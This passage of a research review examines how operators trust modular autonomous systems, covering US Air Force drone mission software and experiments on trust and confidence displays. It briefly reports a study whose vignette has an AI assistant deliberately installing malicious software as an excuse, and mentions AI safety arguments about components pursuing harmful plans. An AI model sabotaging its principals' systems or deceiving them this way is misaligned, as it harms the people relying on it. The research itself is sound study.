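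The midflight switch is useful as an experiment as well as a demonstration, because when two programs fly the same tests on the same aircraft on the same day, any difference in performance is more likely to come from the software. Jensen says the competing programs are not equal, but the Air Force has published no comparison, only a statement that Sidekick and Hivemind "performed as expected". The February CCA flights covered just two of the four possible pairings of Sidekick and Hivemind with the two aircraft. Bradley said Hivemind had flown General Atomics' CCA only in simulation, although it had flown the company's MQ-20.

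*U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded separate contracts for aircraft and for mission software in June. In July one of the aircraft, the YFQ-44A, launched a missile at a digital target. Lattice received the target data and a human authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). The other, the YFQ-42A, fired a missile from its internal weapons bay in November, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

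Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports Shield AI's statement that Hivemind controlled the CCA in the October F-22 test described earlier, then flew several CCAs in formation in a separate test that month. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the formation flight to 26 October and adds that Shield AI did not disclose the number or models of aircraft involved.

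Together the flights show that one company's software can fly another company's aircraft through a government interface. Most of the details come from the suppliers and their customer, who have not published how often operators had to intervene. Without those figures, nobody outside the programme can estimate how likely the software is to be right, which they would need to know to apply the reliance rule.

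### Reasons that concern the institution

The U.S. Air Force's main argument is that replaceable components keep it from depending on one company. In its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter purchases, says that testing A-GRA with several companies proves the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". If one company raised its prices, went bankrupt or refused to support a mission, the service could load another company's program and keep its aircraft.

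Competition is also meant to improve the software. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's largest programmes, says a company eliminated from a competition can keep developing its product and return. Anduril may be an example. In February the Air Force was not considering its Lattice software for the first batch of CCAs, but Primary Ignition, citing Inside Defense, lists Anduril, Shield AI and Collins among the software suppliers the Air Force kept in June.

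Suppliers favor the standard. A Collins executive told Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* that companies could invest in one core program for many aircraft. Shield AI (2026) argues that software upgrades on a standard architecture take weeks, while hardware upgrades take years. Both companies would gain if aircraft manufacturers stopped supplying the mission software, so their forecasts of lower costs are not independent evidence.

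Some dependence remains under A-GRA because flight autonomy belongs with the aircraft, so the Air Force can change the mission program much more easily than the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. Competition also has to continue after the first choice. In late September, Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quoted Helfrich as saying that the service was close to choosing its mission software. If it chose one supplier and stopped paying to test the others, every change to the aircraft would make switching harder.

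### Reasons that concern the operator

The first argument that replaceable components help operators is that they make faults easier to find. Suppose a jet turns left when the pilot expected a right turn, and the aircraft records every message between the mission program and the flight software. If the mission program asked for a left turn, engineers can look for the cause in that program or the information it received. If it asked for a right turn, they can look at the flight software. Without this boundary, they may have to search the whole system. The pilot benefits only if the engineers' finding reaches the cockpit, and in combat it will probably arrive after the mission.

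The boundary also limits the harm from some faults in flight. The flight software can stop the aircraft from exceeding its limits whatever the mission program requests, so a bad update should not make the aircraft crash. But the flight software would not block a turn that is safe to fly but leaves part of a patrol area unwatched, so the pilot still has to judge the mission program.

Narrower components may also be easier to test. Suppose a mission program must handle 50 tactical situations and the flight software 40 flying conditions. Testing every combination takes 2,000 tests, but testing each component alone takes 90. Separate tests are enough only if flying conditions affect tactical decisions solely through messages that the testers have included. If icing slows the aircraft and the interface doesn't report the lower speed, both components may pass their tests but fail together.

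Computer scientists have tried to remove this weakness by proving what each component does and then deriving what the whole will do. In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) model a shop's refund department as six modules. The first receives a claim, the second assigns a member of staff, the third may replace that person once, the fourth approves or rejects the claim, and the last two inform the customer. The researchers show that each module's output triggers the next, and conclude that every claim ends in approval or rejection. A rule can also be checked in only the modules it affects. For example, preventing employees from deciding their own claims requires a condition only in the two modules that assign staff.

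Fettke and Reisig's proof also shows how an assumption can get lost between modules. The step that assigns staff requires an available, authorised person, but the final formula leaves out this requirement. If the only employee authorised to handle an article is the customer who returned it, the rule against deciding one's own claim blocks the assignment and the claim never ends, even though each module works as designed. Fettke and Reisig present only a small case study and leave the full theory to future work, and an AI pilot is much harder to describe exactly than a refund form.

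People can also withdraw trust from one component and keep trusting the rest. Suppose a pilot's jets make 100 turns, half under program A, which is wrong 2% of the time, and half under program B, which is wrong 20% of the time. As in the coastguard example, each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and catches every error, and each uncaught error counts as a loss of 10. A pilot who judges the jets as one system sees an error rate of 11% and checks everything, for a loss of 100. A pilot who relies on A and checks B has an expected loss of 10 from A's errors and a loss of 50 from checks, for a total of 60. If the Air Force replaces B with A, the pilot can stop checking, and the expected loss falls to 20.

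In this example, more specific trust saves 40 units and replacing the component saves another 40, so the operator and the institution contribute separately. An air force that could replace B but left it in service would be using its pilots' attention to make up for not replacing it.

To get these savings, pilots have to know which program is flying each jet. A pilot who has watched the same aircraft for months may carry that trust over to a new program, even though the track record belongs to the old one. Track records should therefore be kept by program and version, not by airframe. Jensen treats new mission software like a student pilot, first testing whether it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then adding harder tasks as confidence grows. He also wants pilots to be able to ask a language model after a flight why the software acted as it did, but that tool is still in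 development.

Some manufacturers reject modular design. The drone company Skydio told Inside Unmanned Systems that it designs perception, planning and control together to optimise them as one system. An operator may be better off with an integrated drone that rarely fails than with a modular one whose more frequent failures are easy to trace. Modularity makes a weak component easier to find and replace, but doesn't guarantee that the available components are good.

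### The same idea outside defence

Engineers are making similar arguments about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks. They call modularity "a trust mechanism in its own right" because it keeps a failure local and open to inspection, and they find that designers in several of these fields divide the work among specialised components. In one power-grid system, separate agents plan a repair, carry it out in an isolated test environment and validate the result, and the system can undo a change that fails.

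In their survey, Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that every mechanism that strengthens trust adds an interface that an attacker can target, and they observe that agents which each behave reasonably can produce unsafe results together. They based their conclusion about modularity on a comparison of designs and did not measure whether operators of modular systems made better decisions.

*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) argues, more conditionally, that well-designed systems of agents may be more trustworthy than a single opaque language model because they expose their interfaces. Its example is the chip designer Arm, which has published how its multiprocessors are allowed to behave without revealing how they work inside. A mission program could come with a similar specification, letting testers check its behaviour without seeing the supplier's secrets.

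Some writers on AI safety go further and propose small, specialised models that engineers assemble when a task needs them and take apart afterwards. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for people to step in. People can check the work between separate components. Each component also has fewer abilities to misuse and less time to pursue a harmful plan. As evidence that the idea is feasible, supporters cite an experiment in which researchers extracted parts of an image-recognition network. Parts that each did a single task usually performed at least as well as the original network, but performance sometimes fell when the researchers combined many of them.

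Perrow's reasoning can also be used to argue against assembling systems on demand, because the components in each new combination may interact in ways nobody has seen. A library of ten components allows 120 sets of three, and testing the ten components separately would not show which of those sets are safe.

### A claim that evidence could refute

The case for replaceable components makes one prediction about operators and another about institutions.

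The prediction is that when one component performs badly, operators who can tell the components apart will check that one more and rely on the others about as much as before. They should then make fewer serious mistakes than operators who supervise an undivided system with the same average reliability. The prediction fails if a fault in one component makes operators doubt all of them, or if telling the components apart takes more attention than it saves. Experiments can test this by having people supervise several machines, one of them faulty.

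If spreading trust across replaceable components works for institutions, a customer should be able to replace a failing or uncooperative supplier's component within a stated time and budget, without losing performance. This prediction fails if only the original supplier can do the integration, or if the switch takes as long as buying a new aircraft. The replacement must also not fail on the same cases as the original, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that failures in systems of agents often cross the boundaries between modules.

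Either prediction could be true without the other. The Air Force could get cheaper and better software from competing suppliers even if one jet's odd turn made its pilots doubt all four.

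## Whether operators judge each component separately

In the example of the two mission programs, relying on A while checking B worked only because B's errors did not change the pilot's opinion of A. If B's errors do change that opinion, the pilot may check every turn, like a pilot who can't tell the programs apart. Matching trust to the task can fail in the same way, because it requires an operator to trust a machine at one job while doubting it at another.

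Trust is called component-specific when an operator judges each machine or component on its own record, and system-wide when the operator judges several of them as one. The pull-down effect, which some call contagion, is a drop in trust in reliable components after a fault in an unreliable one.

A small pull-down can be harmless. Program A is right 98% of the time and the threshold in the example is 90%, so the pilot's estimate of A can fall by up to eight points before the pilot starts checking it needlessly. If the penalty for an uncaught error is 40 units instead of 10, the threshold is 97.5%, and a fall of just over half a point is enough. Experiments that record how often people check a reliable machine are therefore more informative than those that record only a drop in ratings.

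### Process plants and gauges

The earliest experiments suggested that operators trust each component separately. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed and the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews this work and reports that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

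In 1996 Muir and Moray published two experiments on a similar simulated process. When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same system or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

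By that pattern, a pilot who saw a mission program make poor turns near the corners of a patrol area would also doubt its formation flying, but not the flight software that keeps the jet in the air. That would fit the modular view well but be less helpful to anyone who wants operators to trust one program differently for each task.

Later experiments with aircraft gauges had different results. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while tracking a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

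Participants may have lacked the information to tell the aids apart. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, using four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped people do the task better overall, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

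Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid, in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. For some participants the faulty aid gave false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. The researchers measured compliance (acting when an aid reports a failure) and reliance, in the narrow sense of leaving a gauge alone when its aid reports nothing. Both kinds of error lowered participants' dependence on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms lowered it more on both measures. A likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts people and wastes their effort, while they may not notice a miss.

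System-wide trust can also cause overtrust. The average reliability of these eight aids was 96.25%. An operator who assumed that every aid was this reliable, and who checked only aids below 90%, would leave all eight unchecked, including the one that was wrong 30% of the time. With two aids, one perfect and one 70% reliable, the average is 85%, and the same operator would check both. So judging components together leads to wasted checks when faulty components are a large share of the system, and to uncaught errors when they are a small share.

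### Drones and swarms

Supervising uncrewed aircraft is closer to the work of a CCA pilot. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had people supervise four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone's software was inaccurate and participants received information about each drone's performance, they rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones' classifications were always correct. They also verified the software's classifications more often, spent longer on each image and made more mistakes. This is some of the best evidence of harm because the study measured behavior as well as ratings.

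Lopez and colleagues note that the performance information stopped participants from trusting all four drones equally, but did not keep the faulty drone from lowering trust in the rest. Most of the results fall between fully separate and fully shared trust.

Making the drones look different did not lead people to judge them separately either. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others, which Lopez and colleagues describe, half the participants worked with four similar drones, and half with four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups showed system-wide trust in their ratings and in how often they followed the drones' advice. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still saw them all simply as drones.

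In Jackson's master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), participants monitored two drones flying to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson varied drone reliability (60% or 90%) and error type (false alarms or misses). When one drone had low reliability, participants trusted and used the other, perfectly reliable drone less.

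Robots in a swarm coordinate with their nearest neighbours, so they are not independent. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) showed online participants swarms with different numbers of degraded robots. Participants were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its robots degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how well the swarm found its targets. Participants also thought that swarms with more degraded robots found targets and explored the terrain less efficiently.

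It is harder to call this an error, because a supervisor gives a swarm one job and has little use for a separate opinion of each robot. Visible damage may also be a fair warning that a swarm still finding its targets will fail later. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both the swarm's health and its performance, so that people neither abandon a swarm that still works nor overtrust one that is doing badly.

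### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues suspected that results from laboratory tasks might not apply to professional operators. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes their experiment with 13 active and retired fighter pilots who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. Each pilot sat in a cockpit simulator and supervised four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) through six air-to-ground missions. All four CCAs worked perfectly in two missions, and one CCA made an error in each of the other four missions.

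In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe a study that was still collecting data and for which they hoped to recruit 16 pilots. A faulty jet lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one jet to strike a high-value ground target. Pilots then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they would rely on each jet and how much mental effort it had demanded.

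The researchers also tested whether different types of aircraft would help pilots judge each jet separately. In some missions all four jets were the same type, either SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each.

Each pilot made 24 observations, one for each jet in each mission. Four were of faulty jets, 12 were of reliable jets flying beside a faulty one, and eight were of jets in missions without a fault. A pull-down effect would have made trust lower in the 12 than in the eight, but Lyons and colleagues found no significant drop. The pilots reported significantly more workload from the faulty jets, and those who trusted a jet more tended to report less workload from it. Mixing SNAKE and LION jets made no significant difference to trust.

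With 13 pilots, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Suppose we compare each pilot's average rating of reliable jets beside a faulty one with their average rating of jets in fault-free missions, and the difference varies between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. This simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average drop of about 0.85 points, but only about a 38% chance of detecting a drop of half a point. Even if the observed average drop were zero, the true drop could plausibly be as large as 0.6 points. The researchers' statistical model may have been more sensitive, but 24 observations from one pilot provide less information than observations from 24 pilots.

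The result is therefore evidence against the strongest form of system-wide trust, in which a pilot would trust the three good jets as little as the faulty one. The faulty jet may still have slightly lowered trust in the others, and under the reliance rule even a slight drop can change decisions when an error would be grave. Lyons calls the sample small and says that other researchers need to replicate the findings.

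The pilot's choice of a jet for the strike shows how the pilot ranks the jets, but not how much the pilot trusts each one. A pilot who picks one of the three reliable jets ranks the faulty one below it. But if the fault had lowered the pilot's trust in all four jets by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged and the pilot would still pick a reliable one. A better test would let the pilot keep the strike for the crewed aircraft, or inspect a jet's data before sending that jet.

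The fault was also mild. A jet that lags and then catches up does less harm than one that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy, the kind of error Walliser's participants faced. The experiment had no comparison group of novices in the same cockpit, so it can't show that the pilots' experience caused the result. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference between the two aircraft types.

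### Assistants, chatbots and software agents

Lopez and colleagues tried to separate components by giving them different voices. In their study, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through an automated assistant. Half had one voice assistant for the whole house, and half had four, each with its own name, voice and room. All the assistants worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the automation in the living room was right only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

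| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust fell in the living room and rose in the other rooms. The difference between the groups was statistically significant and accounted for about 17% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because a change in one component altered opinions of the others.

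Trust in the reliable rooms rose, however, so the unreliable room did not pull it down, and the rise may not be a fault. The reliable rooms were always right, so students in the one-voice group moved closer to the truth when their trust in those rooms rose from about 46 to 65. They also distinguished more sharply between good and bad automation. After the change, the gap between the living room and the average of the other rooms was 44 points with one voice and 18 with four. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the one-voice group may have become better calibrated, but they respond that opinions of the reliable rooms changed while those rooms' reliability did not. However, the students had also seen 48 more trials by then, which could explain the rise, and the study had no comparison group in which every room stayed reliable.

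The voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Both groups used it less in the living room. Students were very confident that they could do the task by hand, and they handed it to the assistants in fewer than half the trials, so they had little at stake.

One program that does several jobs poses a similar problem. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. In each trial, participants either accepted its output or did the work themselves. People who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right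 direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

On that pattern, an operator whose estimate for one task fell from 90% to 60% would start the next task 9 to 12 points lower. An estimate that would otherwise have been 98% would then fall below a 90% threshold. Biswas and colleagues also found that people's estimates of accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's output, so an error of this size would probably affect reliance. A program's record at one task can be weak evidence about how carefully its makers built the rest, so Biswas and colleagues' expectation that a rational user would start afresh with each task seems too strict. In their experiment, though, the accuracies were set in advance and the carry-over was no help.

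Loss of trust can spread beyond a single product. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others on a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes.

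Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found something similar for moral judgements. About 700 people in each of two experiments read about an AI or human assistant at work that either did its job or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, a chatbot's bad act lowered people's moral opinion of chatbot assistants in general, and a human's bad act lowered their opinion of human assistants. In the second, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. The bad act still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but no longer lowered their opinion of humans.

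This suggests that, in a modular system, a company's good record might not protect it from a rival's scandal. But Manoli and colleagues measured what people thought after reading one story. Their participants did not have to rely on any of the AIs, nor did they see any of them work well afterwards.

Software agents may take over some of the supervising, and *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studies how much AI models check each other's work in a game. After one component failed and recovered, some models became suspicious of components that had never failed. Models of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet types re-checked broadly, which added to the burden of verification across the whole system. Failures that came close together also produced far more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. With ten runs with failures and five without, the differences between models are only descriptive,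 and the burden of checking depends on the rules of that game. Still, replacing a human supervisor with software may not remove the pull-down effect.

### Why the results differ

Lyons's experiment suggests expertise as an explanation, since his pilots had years of flying experience and most other participants were students. The evidence for it is indirect. Foroughi and colleagues found a pull-down effect in an experiment that, according to Lopez and colleagues, used military cadets, who may have had some familiarity with such systems. Cadets lack fighter pilots' experience, but the result means that some military background is not enough to prevent the effect.

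Lopez and colleagues count only three studies of trust in several components that ran over more than one day, two of them by Lee and Moray. These three are among the few that found component-specific trust, and most of the others lasted about an hour. This fits the idea that people start with one opinion of the whole system and form separate opinions of its components as they learn. Practice with the particular system does not explain Lyons's result, because his pilots supervised the simulated jets for only six missions. If experience helped them, it was their general experience of watching other aircraft in formation.

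Workload could explain why people make a single judgement about the whole system. Keller and Rice's participants and Jackson's all had a second task. Lopez and colleagues point out that experiments with system-wide results often have time limits, hard tasks or extra duties, which leave people little freedom to decide how to use each aid. Their own students had no time pressure. But participants who only monitored gauges have also shown system-wide trust, and Lyons's pilots showed no significant pull-down even though they had to fly a mission while watching four jets.

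A busy operator may be right to judge the components together if remembering which program is flying which jet would take more attention than the needless checks that result. An experimenter who counts only those checks would record the choice as a bias.

Realism alone is a less convincing explanation, since a cockpit differs from a screen of gauges in several ways. One that may matter a great deal is whether operators can see that a component is working. Lyons's pilots could see one jet fall behind while the other three held their positions, so they had evidence that the others were sound without having to check. Someone watching an automated gauge or reading a drone's classification of a target can't tell whether the aid is right without checking it, so a known fault elsewhere can make them doubt the answers they haven't checked.

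If that is correct, the pull-down effect should be weaker for faults that show in a jet's movement and stronger for faults in its judgement, such as identifying a target. No one has tested this with pilots. Reported feedback seems less useful than direct observation, since it improved performance in the gauge experiments without leading people to judge each component separately. It also didn't prevent the pull-down effect on trust in Walliser's reliable drones.

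Averages also hide some of the disagreement. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang on how each participant judged one software agent in the presence of another. Some moved their opinions of the two closer together, some kept them separate, and some pushed them further apart, as Lopez's one-voice group did. Moving them together was more common than pushing them apart. If six people in ten lowered their trust in a good machine by 10 points and three in ten raised it by 10, the average would fall by only 3, although nine in ten had changed their minds. An experiment with 13 participants could easily miss a fall that small, and the balance between the two groups could differ from one small sample to the next.

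Whether people see the parts as independent explains the most results. Muir and Moray's operators did not extend their distrust of one component to others. The gauge aids were alike and did the same job side by side, and the same was true of the drones' target recognisers, so participants had good reason to think of each set as copies of one product. The experimenters knew that each aid's errors were independent of the others', but a participant might reasonably have suspected a common cause.

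In a real fleet that suspicion can be correct. Suppose four jets have just received the same update, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a bug. A jet makes an odd turn on 50% of its patrols with the bug and on 2% without it. Before the first patrol, each jet has a 4.4% chance of an odd turn. If one jet then makes an odd turn, the chance that the update is faulty rises to about 57%, and the chance that another jet will do the same on its patrol rises to about 29%. The pilot should then trust all four less. If the other three run a different program and share nothing else that could have caused the turn, their chance of an odd turn doesn't change, and the pilot should trust them as much as before.

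So neither kind of trust is right in general. Lopez and colleagues note that when a processing plant is safe only if every subsystem works, designers may want operators to stop using all the subsystems after one fault. Operators need to know which components share a possible cause of failure. An aircraft's appearance is a poor guide to this, particularly under a standard such as A-GRA, which lets identical jets run programs from different companies and different jets run the same program. A pilot in Lyons's simulator who learned to distinguish SNAKE from LION would be able to tell the aircraft types apart, but software that both types carry may have caused an odd turn.

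## Whether confidence displays, training and experience improve reliance

An operator who knows which program is flying each jet still has to judge how likely that program's latest turn is to be right. Designers can show that probability on a display, trainers can teach operators where a machine tends to fail, and operators can learn from practice. As with trust repair, these remedies should be judged by whether people rely on the machine when it is right and check it when it is wrong, not by whether their trust rises. A remedy that makes people accept more of a machine's output, right or wrong, reduces disuse but increases misuse.

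### What makes a confidence score useful

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the machine succeeds, so about 80% of the cases marked 80% turn out to be right. The operator can then use the score as *p* in the reliance rule. If an uncaught error is ten times as bad as a check, the operator can accept a case marked 95% without checking it, but should check one marked 80%.

A calibrated score can still be useless if it doesn't distinguish ships from small boats. If the coastguard's display showed the agent's average of 89.4% beside every vessel, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would still have to check every vessel. An inflated score can be worse than none. If the display showed 92% for small boats, the operator would leave every vessel unchecked and lose 106 units per shift, whereas checking them all would lose 100.

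Engineers test whether confidence scores are calibrated by collecting past cases with the same score and counting how many were right. They need many cases to test high scores. Among 100 cases marked 99%, they should expect about one error, but if the true accuracy were 97%, they would still see no more than one error about 19% of the time. Scores that were calibrated on past cases can also be wrong when conditions change. For example, jamming can make a jet's scores too high.

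In the US Army Research Laboratory position paper *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues say that confidence scores help only if accurate scores exist and people can use them. They see large gaps in both. They also want displays to show where uncertainty comes from when several systems contribute to one decision.

A pilot who sees only a combined confidence score can't tell whether the reports behind it are independent. Suppose a radar signal is equally likely to come from a missile battery or a decoy, and each of four jets reports a battery with 80% confidence. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 99.6%. If all four jets are reading the same deceptive transmission, they have only one piece of evidence between them and the probability is still 80%.

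### Misleading scores in an F-16 simulator

The simulator experiment by Scielzo and Lin tested what people do when the scores are wrong. Each of the 28 participants flew four missions of up to 15 minutes and had to decide in each which of five tracks were real targets and which were decoys. The scores, which combined the four CCAs' sensor data, were accurate throughout one mission and misleading throughout another. In a third they were accurate for three tracks and then misleading, and in the fourth they were misleading for three tracks and then accurate. After each decision, participants saw a message showing whether the track was a real target or a decoy.

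Participants followed the recommendations more often, and identified more tracks correctly, in the two missions that began with accurate scores. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet as they flew, and the ratings averaged 3.82 in those missions and 2.37 in the two that began with misleading scores. Following a misleading score less often is the right response, so the difference in how often participants followed the recommendations is better evidence about reliance than a change in trust alone.

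However, the participants learned the truth after every decision, whereas a pilot in combat may never find out whether a target was a decoy. The experiment also had no mission without scores, so it can't show whether people did better with the display than they would have with the jets' separate data alone.

Trust depended mainly on how a mission began. It was about as high in the mission with three accurate scores followed by two misleading ones as in the mission with five accurate scores, and significantly higher than in the mission that began badly and ended well. Marusich and colleagues describe the same pattern in other research, where people's trust lags behind changes in a machine's reliability. Participants in Scielzo and Lin's missions had only two tracks in which to notice the change, so their slowness is understandable. But a pilot whose jet enters a jammed area may also get only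 one or two chances to notice.

In the paper's table of missions, the third mission has only misleading scores and the fourth begins with two accurate ones, but the text describes them the other way round. The trust ratings fit the text, so the table probably swaps the two missions. This leaves some doubt about exactly how many scores were accurate in the mission that began well, but not about the difference a good start made.

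Scielzo and Lin don't report how often participants checked a combined score against the data from individual jets, which would show whether they checked at the right moments. The trust ratings that participants entered in flight were not significantly related to performance, but scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated at 0.48 with how often they followed the recommendations. Both researchers work for CAE USA, which makes simulators and training systems and paid for the study, and they recommend their own trust scale to other researchers.

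The exercise's rules also fixed the threshold for acting on a score at 80%. Under the reliance rule, that threshold is right when the loss from an uncaught error is five times the loss from making a check. That ratio may suit a missile wasted on a decoy, but not a strike that could kill civilians. Commanders still have to set the threshold even when a display supplies the probability.

### False alarms and misses

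Many displays give a warning or stay silent instead of showing a number. They can fail by giving a false alarm or missing a real danger, and these errors should affect an operator differently.

Suppose two collision warning systems are each tested in 100 encounters, half of them dangerous, and each is right in 80. The first sounds in all 50 dangerous encounters but also in 20 safe ones, so its alarms are right 71% of the time and its silence is always right. The second never sounds in a safe encounter but misses 20 dangerous ones, so its alarms are always right and its silence is right 71% of the time. An operator should question the first system's alarms and the second system's silence, even though the two are equally accurate.

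In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid tended to miss dangers, and relied on its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a trust rating would not have shown the difference in behaviour, and neither would software that estimates trust during a mission.

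When Jackson and colleagues made false alarms and misses equally noticeable, both reduced trust by about the same amount. This also supports the idea that false alarms did more harm than misses in the gauge experiments because people noticed them more.

Dixon and Wickens had already drawn this distinction in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Using a simulated drone flight with a heavy workload, they linked false alarms to how operators acted on warnings, and misses to how they relied on the system when no alarm sounded. A designer can apply the distinction by telling operators how often an alarm is right and how often silence is right, instead of giving one overall reliability figure.

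Operators of reliable systems see few errors to learn from. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides from the same line of research, describes the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments as unrealistically high. At that rate a participant sees about 30 errors in 100 trials, whereas an operator who handles 100 cases with an aid that fails once in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing none. People who adjust well to frequent errors in a laboratory may therefore see no errors to adjust to at work.

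### Language models that express doubt

Some claims in a language model's answer can be much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They had 192 people each answer eight hard medical questions with help from prewritten model answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, the second saw one score for the whole answer, the third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw the model's least certain words highlighted. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

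| Display | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighted words raised acceptance by about six points whether the model was right or wrong, so people relied on it more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

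People who saw scores for each step searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty. They searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), whereas the group without scores showed no significant difference. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that this display steers people away from checking facts for themselves. Under the reliance rule it may be an improvement, because people checked less often but more selectively, and were about as accurate as those who saw no uncertainty.

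Participants' checks were weak. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the answers, but only half were right. If checks seldom find errors, better information about when to check can't improve accuracy much.

The scores were also weak. Villavicencio and colleagues used an older, small OpenAI model and deliberately left its scores unadjusted, noting that language models often remain overconfident when wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displaying scores of that quality, but it can't show the effect of well-calibrated scores.

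A model can also express doubt in words. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews experiments in which such phrases changed people's trust, reliance and task performance. The wording matters, according to earlier work by Kim and colleagues that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Either phrase is less precise than a number. "I'm not sure" could mean 85% or 40% confidence. An operator who checks anything below 90% would check in both cases, but one who checks anything below 60% would check only at 40%.

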